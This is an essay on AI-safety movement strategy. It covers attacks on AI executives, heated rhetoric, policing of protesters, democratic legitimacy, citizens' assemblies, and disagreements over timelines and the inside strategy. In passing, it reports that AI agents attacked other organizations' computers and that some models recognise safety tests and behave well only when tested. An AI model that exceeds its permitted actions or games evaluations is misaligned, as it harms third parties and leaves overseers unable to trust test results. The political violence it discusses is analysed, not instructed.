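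This should reassure campaigners only up to a point. If the rate stayed at one in six million and the number of very hostile people grew by half, there would be 15 attackers instead of ten, though nobody could identify them beforehand. The rate might also fall if the newcomers were less angry or joined peaceful organizations, or rise if campaigners spoke as though violence were reasonable. Most of the argument about responsibility is about what changes that rate, and there is no good data on this for AI.

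### Whether heated language shares the blame

Before any of these attacks happened, John Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety over a remark that surfaced in podcast clips. He had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was for people to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". The center explained that the connotation of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that it would be reasonable to shut AI down once the public learned companies were risking their lives.

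Sherman's explanation may well be true, but listeners still heard him name an act and a target. The center was right to worry that some would take him literally, even if only one in several million would. The case is less useful as evidence that heated language causes violence. The federal announcement of charges doesn't connect Moreno-Gama with Sherman, and the resemblance between the remark and a threat to burn down OpenAI's building doesn't show that one led to the other. The center's decision does show that a mainstream safety group would give up a skilled communicator who had talked about arson.

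jasmi.news takes a middle position. Its writer doesn't hold AI safety advocates or critical journalists at fault for the attacks, but calls such violence "an expected consequence", especially of the more inflammatory rhetoric. This seems right as far as it goes. A speaker can foresee that a huge audience will include a few unstable people without being to blame for what they do. Techdirt puts more of the weight on "AI Doomerism", and wants to examine how fear of a technology turns into threats against the people who build it.

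Frightening talk about AI also comes from the companies building it. Bernie Sanders made a widely shared video largely out of clips of AI executives describing how AI might replace people or escape control. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports that some experts think the industry's habit of presenting disruptive AI as inevitable can make people desperate. That is the third premise of the argument for violence, and here the companies supply it. After the attack, Altman wrote that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", SFist (2026) reported.

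Altman also suggested that a critical profile published that week in *The New Yorker* might have played a role, but he offered no evidence that Moreno-Gama had read it. Even if Moreno-Gama had read it, that would be a bad reason for magazines to stop publishing profiles of powerful people. Anyone who argues that words lead to violence needs a way to distinguish reckless words from accurate ones that a violent person happened to read.

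Moreno-Gama's post described the danger of AI in much the same terms as a sober warning from an insider. He wrote that AI executives were "gambling with your future", which is very close to what Jacob Coxon, who had worked inside the companies, said when he resigned from Anthropic five months later. The post differed in calling the people involved psychopaths who were "almost nothing like you". A movement could drop that kind of language entirely without weakening its argument.

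PauseAI US already has rules of this kind. It bans illegal activity and signs with any image that could suggest violence, such as blood. It also forbids figurative language that someone could take as a threat, which would rule out Sherman's remark. These rules barely limit the group's message, since a sign can still say that AI might kill everyone, but they can't do much to restrain a stranger who reads that message at home.

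### Whether organized politics gives anger an outlet

PauseAI rejects the charge that it radicalizes people, arguing that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), it argued that frightened people look for something to do, and that the alternative to organized protest is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". On this view, silencing the campaigners would remove the people urging restraint and leave the fear in place.

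Moreno-Gama's history fits both this theory and its opposite. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He attended no events and joined no campaigns. PauseAI can say that he was the kind of isolated person an organization never drew in. A critic can argue that he spent two years around people who talked about the end of the world and didn't take the peaceful route even though he had every chance to.

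Kirchner's case is more informative because he was at the center of an activist group, Stop AI. If the group's account is accurate, belonging to it didn't keep him peaceful. But other members noticed the change in him, cut off his access to money and told the police, whereas nobody might have had the chance to intervene if he had been isolated.

According to PauseAI US, Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them take illegal action such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI's strict rules kept it law-abiding partly by sending its most impatient members to a group with fewer people to hold them back. Stop AI then expelled Kirchner too. In a public statement, it assured him that he hadn't crossed a line he couldn't come back from, and it ended with "We WILL win". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the slogan was badly inappropriate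 on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked.

Transformer supports the outlet theory by comparing AI with climate change. Activists have warned for decades that a warming planet threatens human life, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. The comparison counts against the view that talk of catastrophe leads directly to murder, but climate change is slower than the AI catastrophe some people fear, and no small group of companies could end it by stopping.

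The American campaign against abortion is a less comfortable comparison. Its most committed members also believe that identifiable people are killing on a vast scale and that the law permits it. Its supporters had peaceful outlets, including lobbying, marches, churches and a major political party, yet extremists have murdered 11 people in attacks on clinics and their staff since 1993. Almost everyone in the movement was peaceful, and there might have been more killings without it. But a large, well-organized lawful movement did not prevent every killing, and AI campaigners shouldn't promise that theirs will.

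Lawful outlets for public anger probably also have to produce results if they are to prevent violence. The jasmi.news writer thinks the conflict will end peacefully only through a large political bargain that addresses the public's main fears about AI and shares out its gains. People who vote, march and write letters for years without result may start to believe the third premise, that lawful politics has failed. If so, the local ballot measures of November 2026 may have done more to keep the peace than any statement condemning violence, because they let voters who hated data centers stop some of them.

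### The "anti-tech extremism" label

Recent US intelligence documents warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centers, according to Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026). The socialist magazine objects that the label treats worries about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power as a single obstacle to progress, and that calling protest extreme is a quick way to silence it.

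The authorities have good reason to investigate. Somebody shot at a councilor's home with a child inside, and the document in the Altman case allegedly listed executives' names and addresses. The US attorney in San Francisco said his office would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. That test is careful, at least on paper, because it depends on what a person did and why, and so excludes people who merely hate data centers.

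*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document that shows Philadelphia police scanning social media for posts against AI data centers. The First Amendment protects speech, so by the police's own description they were watching lawful activity. Base rates suggest that this monitoring would find very few real threats. A test that is 99% accurate on harmless people can still flag 600,000 of them, and a search for angry posts will be far less accurate.

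In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people who further the "goals" of a foreign power through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, interprets the warning as aimed at opponents of AI, because Trump had begun calling their cause a Chinese conspiracy two days earlier. The warning doesn't mention a particular protest, so this is an inference, but the timing makes it reasonable. A resident who read both might well skip the next rally.

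The industry also wants closer ties with the police. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry lobbyists have spent months seeking wider powers for AI companies and federal agencies to exchange information about US citizens. Companies need to be able to report threats they receive, but they are also a party to the political dispute, and they would help decide which of their critics the government looks at.

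If PauseAI is right that lawful protest keeps some people from violence, then frightening people away from protest is itself a security risk. It could also deprive the police of their best source of information. The police learned about Kirchner from other activists, who trusted them enough to call. Activists who expect the police to treat them all as extremists may hesitate to report one of their own.

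## Democratic legitimacy as an argument for mass mobilization

Someone could doubt that public pressure will slow AI, or expect it to produce bad laws, and still think that campaigners are right to organize the public. They might believe that people have a right to a say in whether a company gambles with their lives, however they use it. The argument has four premises:

1. People who face a grave risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it.
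2. A few companies are now taking such a risk for everyone.
3. Ordinary institutions have not given the public a say.
4. Mass mobilization is a proper way for people to get one.

Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, has made a similar argument about data centers. In the New Republic interview *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, Taylor said that democracy means people having a say in the conditions that affect their lives, and added that "we weren't asked whether we want this AI revolution."

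The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, relies on the same idea. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the public would still have to approve a system that every scientist considered safe. The announcement, Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement doesn't specify how much buy-in would be enough or who would measure it.

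### Who should have a say

*The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the first premise to a rule of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Political theorists now call it the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to take part in making it.

Modern states mostly give the vote to citizens who live inside their borders. Robert Goodin, who defends the all-affected principle, explains in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that this once made sense because people dealt most often and most deeply with those who lived nearby. A vote among neighbors therefore included most of the people with a stake in the result. But states and companies now affect people far away. Goodin concludes that foreigners should have a vote where a state's laws strongly affect them,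 perhaps only on those laws.

Few technologies fit the principle as well as frontier AI. If a laboratory in San Francisco lost control of a superintelligent system, people in Lagos would be in as much danger as people across the street. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so on Goodin's view they can't accept or refuse the risk on everyone's behalf, and even a clear American vote to press ahead would not give the companies permission.

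In *Who Should Decide* (2024), Laura Valentini doubts that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to make it. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a rejected suitor may care deeply about whom someone marries but has no say in the choice. Valentini accepts that decision-makers should often weigh the interests of the people they affect, but this doesn't require giving those people a vote. A strategist who prefers to work through experts could agree, and argue that a good regulator would protect everyone's survival without asking for their opinions.

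However, the suitor has no right to marry a particular person, while everyone has a right not to be killed. Appealing to that right makes a better objection to the companies, but it is no longer an argument for majority rule, because if each person has a right not to be put in danger, a majority can't simply vote it away. Not every risk of death can require permission, or nobody could drive a car. The premise has to be limited to unusually large risks, and people disagree about whether AI poses one.

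Goodin also points out that the all-affected principle determines only who should vote on the matters people settle by voting. Another principle is needed to determine which matters those are. A company could claim that the software it writes is a private matter, like a marriage. That defense is weak if the software might kill strangers, but a campaigner has to answer it with evidence of danger rather than an appeal to democracy.

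Other critics would keep the vote within national borders. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the state should determine who belongs to the voting public, and that rival theories pay too little attention to what democracy needs to work. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes a more radical objection by F.G. Whelan, who thought democratic theory can't settle who belongs to the voting public, because a vote presupposes a group of voters. If Song is right, Americans acting through Congress are the proper people to regulate American companies, and a national campaign needs no permission from abroad.

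### People who want AI's benefits

A ban on superintelligence would also affect people who never agreed to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out how a ban could work, concedes that a ban would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and might last for decades. Someone with an incurable disease could reasonably object that nobody had consulted them.

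*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that if people get a say because they have something at stake, those with more at stake might deserve a bigger say. Extinction would kill everyone, so that part of the stake is fairly equal, but the benefits of AI would probably be much less equal. One signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence gave this inequality as the reason for signing. *The perpetual technological cage* argues that unless the world agrees to build superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the gains.

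Requiring everyone's consent doesn't settle whether AI development should continue, because one objector could block development and one patient hoping for a cure could block a ban. Someone has to ask permission first, and normally it is the person creating the danger. A later public can also lift a pause, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. These are good reasons to make the companies ask, although a patient who dies during the pause won't be there for the later decision. Campaigners who want a worldwide vote should be prepared to lose it, because people in some countries, including China, seem much keener on AI than Americans are.

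### Whether anyone has asked the public

The claim that companies are taking a grave risk on everyone's behalf depends on how dangerous AI is, but Taylor's version depends less on the answer. Taylor considers a lot of the talk about superintelligence science fiction. But in Taylor's account, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both put the chance that AI will annihilate humanity at 20% to 25% and find that acceptable. It is wrong to point a gun you believe may be loaded at someone and pull the trigger, even if the gun turns out to be empty. Still, this only shows that the executives are reckless by their own estimates. People who think AI poses no such danger will see less need for a public vote on it.

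Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) supports the claim that institutions have left the public out. It says that a handful of executives made the rules for social media in their own interest, and that the same companies are now the main rule-makers for AI. Taylor's more local evidence is that developers often negotiate data centers under nondisclosure agreements, so even much of a city council may not know what is planned.

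Because of such secrecy, residents had no say over a particular building. The broader complaint was easier to defend when Taylor made it in June, before voters decided dozens of ballot measures on data centers and elected a Congress whose new majority plans AI bills. But no electorate has voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Defenders of the AI companies can answer that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, but the inventors of those technologies didn't warn that their work might kill everyone. Reactor builders need a government's permission because an accident could harm people who never chose the risk. If AI developers are right about the danger, the same reason would apply to training a frontier model.

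### Whether a poll is a mandate

A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cited a poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is good evidence that the public hasn't agreed to the present race. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular law, because people can want proof of safety without having thought about what they would give up while waiting for it.

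Most respondents to such polls have probably heard little of the argument for or against extinction risk. A small study suggests how much hearing that argument can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about why superintelligence could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

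On average, they raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
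| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Supporters of mobilization can take this as a sign that polls understate how worried an informed public would be. A skeptic can reply that newcomers move toward whatever they have just heard, and that an hour with an optimist might have moved them the other way. The study can't show which reading is right, because it had only one speaker, who also co-wrote it, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so their results are weak evidence. But if an hour can move a newcomer by 12 points, opinion on this subject isn't yet firm.

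Voters' ignorance doesn't usually invalidate a democratic decision, since people elect governments without studying most of their policies. But an election follows a campaign in which both sides can make their case, and voters can remove the winners later. A poll has neither safeguard. A mandate for a pause would therefore be more convincing if it came from an election in which candidates had debated the pause.

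### Anger and considered judgment

Angry people have as much right to a say as calm ones, and someone who learns that a company is risking their life has good reason to be angry. But hostility to AI can come from many things besides a judgment about catastrophic risk. If a campaigner counts someone who hates the noise from a data center as a supporter of an international pause, the campaigner is deciding for that person, which is also what AI companies are accused of doing.

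The legitimacy argument also limits how campaigners may mobilize people. If the aim is to let people decide for themselves, misleading them about AI's water use or the timing of an existential catastrophe defeats that aim, even if they end up opposing AI. The argument therefore supports informing people and drawing attention to the issue, but gives much less support to stirring up anger for its own sake.

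Deliberation is a way to find out what people think once they have heard the evidence. In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen at least partly by lot hears from experts, discusses the subject and makes recommendations. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, held one with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they selected the group:

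- They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland.
- 734 people completed a survey about AI.
- 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days.
- A weighted draw picked 40, to match the population on age, sex, education and politics as closely as possible.

The 40 participants spent two weekends learning about AI, choosing which issues mattered most and writing 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for workers changing careers, labels for human-made work and action against cybercrime. They thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and wanted limits on what AI systems can decide on their own. Their motto was "AI, good servant, bad master". But the report's summary of the proposals doesn't include a ban on superintelligence or a pause.

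After four days of discussion, the assembly's members mostly asked for ordinary regulation. This result deserves weight because 63% of those surveyed beforehand had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, so the members shared a version of the safety movement's fear or lived among people who did. However, the assembly met before the AI cyberattacks of 2026, and a group meeting now might choose differently. The organizers were also AI researchers, who stand to gain from research funding. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and those willing to attend were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the right, although the draw for places partly corrected this.

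The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab runs larger exercises called deliberative polls, in which people read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. In one held the same month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial uses. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, which covered how agents should behave, a topic companies can accept, but not whether anyone should build more powerful ones.

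A month earlier, the lab had held a poll on Colorado's AI law with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Control groups help separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of that month's news, and the Harvard and Swiss exercises had none. But the Colorado law covers algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, so this poll wasn't about frontier AI either.

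An assembly could take up the question these exercises left out. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) thinks assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterward whether officials acted properly, but are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical failure. In an emergency, officials would have to act, but within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand. Belgium's government held a citizens' panel on AI over three weekends during the country's 2024 presidency of the European Union, Missions Publiques reports. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

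An assembly of 40 citizens has no power over a company. A large crowd can frighten a politician, but its members may not have agreed on much. The two could work together if a mass campaign demanded an assembly on superintelligence and a promise from legislators to vote on its recommendations. The campaigners would have to accept that the assembly might disagree with them.

### Moratoria and democratic control

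Some on the left want public control of AI but think data center bans are a bad way to get it. Holly Buck, who studies environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, made this case in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. Buck called a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it was meant to stop. It could do so by protecting companies that already own large data centers from new competitors. Buck also expects the industry to move its environmental harms to places with cheaper labor and weaker government. Instead of a moratorium, Buck would regulate AI as a public utility.

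The point about moving harm elsewhere is serious under the all-affected principle. A town that refuses a data center exercises its own right to a say, but the data center may then be built where residents have less chance to refuse.

Taylor and the environmental organizer Saul Levin replied to Buck in *The Guardian*. Taylor summarized the reply in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. She agreed that democratic governance of AI was desirable but said that "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control". Data centers are chokepoints where people without money or access to the president can meet and push back. Taylor also thinks that democratic control must include the option to refuse AI in schools or at work, while a utility seems designed to supply it to everyone.

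Taylor is right that a plan for public control needs some force behind it. But this means the argument from legitimacy depends partly on results. Mobilization doesn't have to produce good laws, but it does have to give people some real influence, because people have no say if everyone in power ignores their protest. Local bans give people influence over local questions. Whether they also give people influence over frontier AI depends on whether campaigners can use them to win something larger.

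Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, take a position between Buck's and Taylor's. They support the local campaigns but worry that data centers distract people from AI companies' power over politics and the economy. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier on Security), they also call for measures including state regulation and a tax on AI computation. A tax would give the public a share of the profits but would do little for people who fear that AI might kill them.

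### Whether a strategist may keep the public out

Suppose a strategist is convinced that involving the public would make a catastrophe more likely, perhaps by tying up Congress in a partisan fight. Whether the strategist should involve the public anyway depends partly on what makes democracy valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging democracy by its outcomes from judging it by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness. If only outcomes matter, the strategist should avoid involving the public whenever that is safer. Valentini gives this view some support by treating democracy as a set of institutions that values such as equality, peace and security justify in some circumstances but not others. Valentini's exceptions, however, are unstable and bitterly divided societies, not subjects that experts find difficult.

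*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the similar question of whether a superintelligent AI could have the right to govern people. It argues that making better policy would not be enough. It cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognize, and John Rawls, who thought political power needs a justification citizens can reasonably accept. The same objection applies to human experts, so a strategist who wouldn't let a wiser machine rule people for their own good can't easily claim that right for the AI safety movement.

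This principle is harder to defend when the stakes are very large. If involving the public raised the probability of extinction from 10% to 12%, the expected death toll would rise by about 160 million. Hardly anyone who knew those figures were right would still insist on a fair procedure. But the strategist doesn't know that, and people who trust their own judgment about who should handle a dangerous technology have a poor record in this field, as the founding of OpenAI shows. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom *Cognitive Comparability* also cites, argues that diverse groups who deliberate together do better than individual experts. If she is right, the strategist may also be wrong about the public, although her claim is about deliberation and wouldn't cover an angry crowd.

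Whether avoiding the public is undemocratic also depends on how it is done. Hiding the risk is undemocratic because people can't object to a danger they have never heard of. But people can still decide how much risk to accept if experts withhold only the instructions for a biological weapon. Nobody has a duty to organize a march, either. An expert who briefs elected legislators leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove, and one who argues publicly against a mass movement is taking part in democratic debate.

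A strategist can test whether a plan is democratically legitimate by asking whether it would still work if the public knew about it. Anton Leicht's case against a popular movement passes this test, because he made it openly and anyone who disagreed could still organize a movement. A plan that would fail once voters learned of it takes the decision away from them, much as the AI companies have.

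## The beliefs that decide which side a strategist takes

John Sherman and Andy Masley both fear advanced AI. Sherman wants safety advocates to seek out neighbors who are angry about data centers. Masley thinks that laws against data centers would hardly slow frontier AI and might take the place of better ones. They want the same outcome, so the disagreement must come from what they believe about AI and politics. A crux is a belief such that changing it would change a person's conclusion, and four of them explain much of the dispute:

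- How soon will dangerous AI arrive?
- Does safety need a simple halt or finely tuned rules?
- Is the inside strategy working?
- Will hostility to AI grow whatever campaigners do?

### How soon dangerous AI will arrive

Joe Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that people may be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. Anyone who agrees needs a strategy that works almost immediately.

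Mass mobilization is usually slow. Even Europe's turn against GM crops took about three years. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a campaigner with a lifetime of work on economic equality and emissions, describes a contest in which the people and the experts face corporations and governments. The campaigner writes that such contests are slow at best and that there is probably no time for that.

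But laws written by experts also take years. In an October letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) doubted that governments would regulate sufficiently in time, even with the companies asking them to. A forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive rarely decides by itself which side a strategist takes. Someone who expects it by 2028 could lose hope in both strategies, or hope for another sudden alarm like the one in September 2026, which spread faster than any campaign. Someone who expects it in 2045 has time to build a movement, but other causes also have more time to take it over.

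Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are worthless. Nobody has a sound method for making them, so nobody can know whether a delay would help. People who want a delay assume that society will handle the technology better later. Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years could mean that superintelligence arrives when they are less competent. If persuaded that superintelligence was coming soon, Landau-Taylor would want it even sooner, before institutions declined further.

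Landau-Taylor would prefer that people who fear AI work on repairing institutions in general, so that regulators understand the industries they regulate and engineers run technology companies. Landau-Taylor also argues that safety advocates have sped up AI before and would do so again by alarming governments, which is one of the ways of speeding up AI that critics warn about.

A reader gave a good answer to the argument about delay in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, also titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. If AI is dangerous, it will probably do a lot of damage before it can wipe anyone out, and slower development gives people longer to respond to that damage and fix their mistakes. That prediction looks better after 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations' computers and the company paused some of its training. A delay also gives technical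 researchers more time, and their results accumulate even while governments decline. Landau-Taylor's argument is stronger when nobody uses the delay. Repairing institutions would probably take decades, so it is little help to anyone who shares Benton's forecast.

### A halt or detailed rules

Strategists who think safety requires a halt, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and David Krueger, have more use for a mass movement than those who want detailed rules. A movement can demand that companies stop, but it can't easily demand a particular standard for auditing them. Anton Leicht, the clearest example of a strategist who wants detailed rules, thinks the useful rules change too fast for a movement to follow.

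The LessWrong post *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* favors using public hostility to block things, but concedes that hostility can backfire and already has, in laws like the EU's AI Act. So even a supporter of using public hostility doesn't trust it to produce good detailed rules.

The public may prefer a ban whatever strategists recommend. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post on political science and AI, argues that radical demands are easier to communicate than moderate ones, and that condemnation by elites no longer does much to offset that advantage. For example, a promise to stop AI from taking people's jobs is easier to communicate than a thoughtful retraining program.

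Safety advocates don't agree on detailed rules either. Landau-Taylor notes that some want the law to require models to pass safety benchmarks, while others think this would falsely reassure people about future systems. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, and others want conciliation and a treaty. Opportunists can easily use a movement that agrees only that something must be done, though the bills to ban superintelligence now give campaigners something to unite behind.

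The choice between a halt and rules is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, placed second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks plans for preventing an AI catastrophe by how much political will they need. The table shows the first four plans.

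| Plan | Who has to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of its computing power |

Public pressure could help most with the first two plans, because they depend on governments. But Plan A is a slow, controlled advance rather than a permanent stop, and someone would have to decide what developers could do in each of its ten years. Even a complete halt needs rules about which chips count and who inspects them. Both policies therefore need experts to work out the rules and politicians willing to pass them.

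Strategists disagree about whether a lack of political will is the main thing holding AI safety back. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, written by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI, says good practices already exist but nobody enforces them. It estimates that serious regulation would probably remove most of the risk. Leicht thinks general political support is unlikely to be the bottleneck, because the public already sides with the safety movement.

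### What the inside strategy has achieved

The inside strategy's biggest American success was an executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A law would have been harder to undo, but passing one would have required far more support in Congress.

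The government institutes that test frontier models have lasted longer. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and both survived a change of government, though they dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They give governments staff who understand the models, but neither began with the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

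The European Union's AI Act has more force. The EU has delayed parts of it, but the rules for general-purpose models are in effect. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. The act doesn't limit how fast a company can advance. Industry also has more access than civil society to the officials who apply it. According to *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings with the Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society did.

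The leading companies have also adopted safety policies, promising to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when they find them. They write these policies themselves and can change them. Benton, who saw one company's safety work from the inside, thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but Benton attributed that partly to luck.

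Institutes and company policies depend on tests, and the tests are becoming less reliable. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, is itself a product of the inside strategy. It found that some models have learned to tell a safety test from ordinary use, according to the summary in Fattahi (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass and still be dangerous. The report also found that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do.

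The inside strategy has produced a good deal of information and access, along with some binding rules, including state laws on frontier AI. But none of these measures limits the pace of development, which is what people who fear a catastrophe within a few years most want. They therefore see the record as a failure, while someone who expects to have 20 years can see it as a reasonable start.

A poor record may also mean that too few people have tried. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI contained the word "takeover", though a word search misses submissions that described the same danger in other terms.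 The writer's job is to arrange such conversations, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimate. However, ControlAI's success with British lawmakers is evidence that briefings can work.

Awareness may not be enough, however, because officials who understand the risk can still decide that speed matters more. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals, who were already taking AI seriously. One respondent predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development, though this is a single opinion and predates the cyberattacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

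### Bengio's call to leave the companies

In September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches that Bengio considered very similar to his own. Few advocates have had better access to people in power. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions.

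On October 8, Transformer published a letter from Bengio to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Company heads said they had a choice, but he thought they didn't act as if they believed it. He admitted that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing work he loved, and asked his readers to consider honestly whether they wanted to take part in work that might be leading to a catastrophe.

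Bengio accepted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. They can also make a warning more credible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. If everyone who took Bengio's advice had left a year earlier, Coxon might have had no support inside the company. The researchers who stayed might also have been less careful on average.

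Bengio also has a stake in this. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and along with its warning, the letter invites researchers to join that kind of work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His stake doesn't make his judgment of the companies wrong.

In his letter, Bengio rejects part of the inside strategy but doesn't call for mass mobilization. He asks researchers to change employers and doesn't ask the public to do anything. Later that month, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). That is still an appeal from experts to governments. Bengio seems to have concluded that persuading companies from within has failed but that persuading governments is still worth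 trying.

### Whether hostility will grow anyway

Some strategists think public hostility to AI is coming whatever safety advocates do, so the only choice left is whether to steer it.

jasmi.news calls backlash the inevitable result of waking a whole country up to AI. The newsletter draws on Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap*, which argues that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new and displaced few workers, whereas the power loom replaced weavers, who fought it. If Frey is right, hostility to AI will depend on how many jobs it replaces, and campaigners can do little about that. Better publicity won't help the industry much either, according to The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told the magazine that many Americans doubt they will be among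 AI's winners because of how technology has treated them over the past 20 years.

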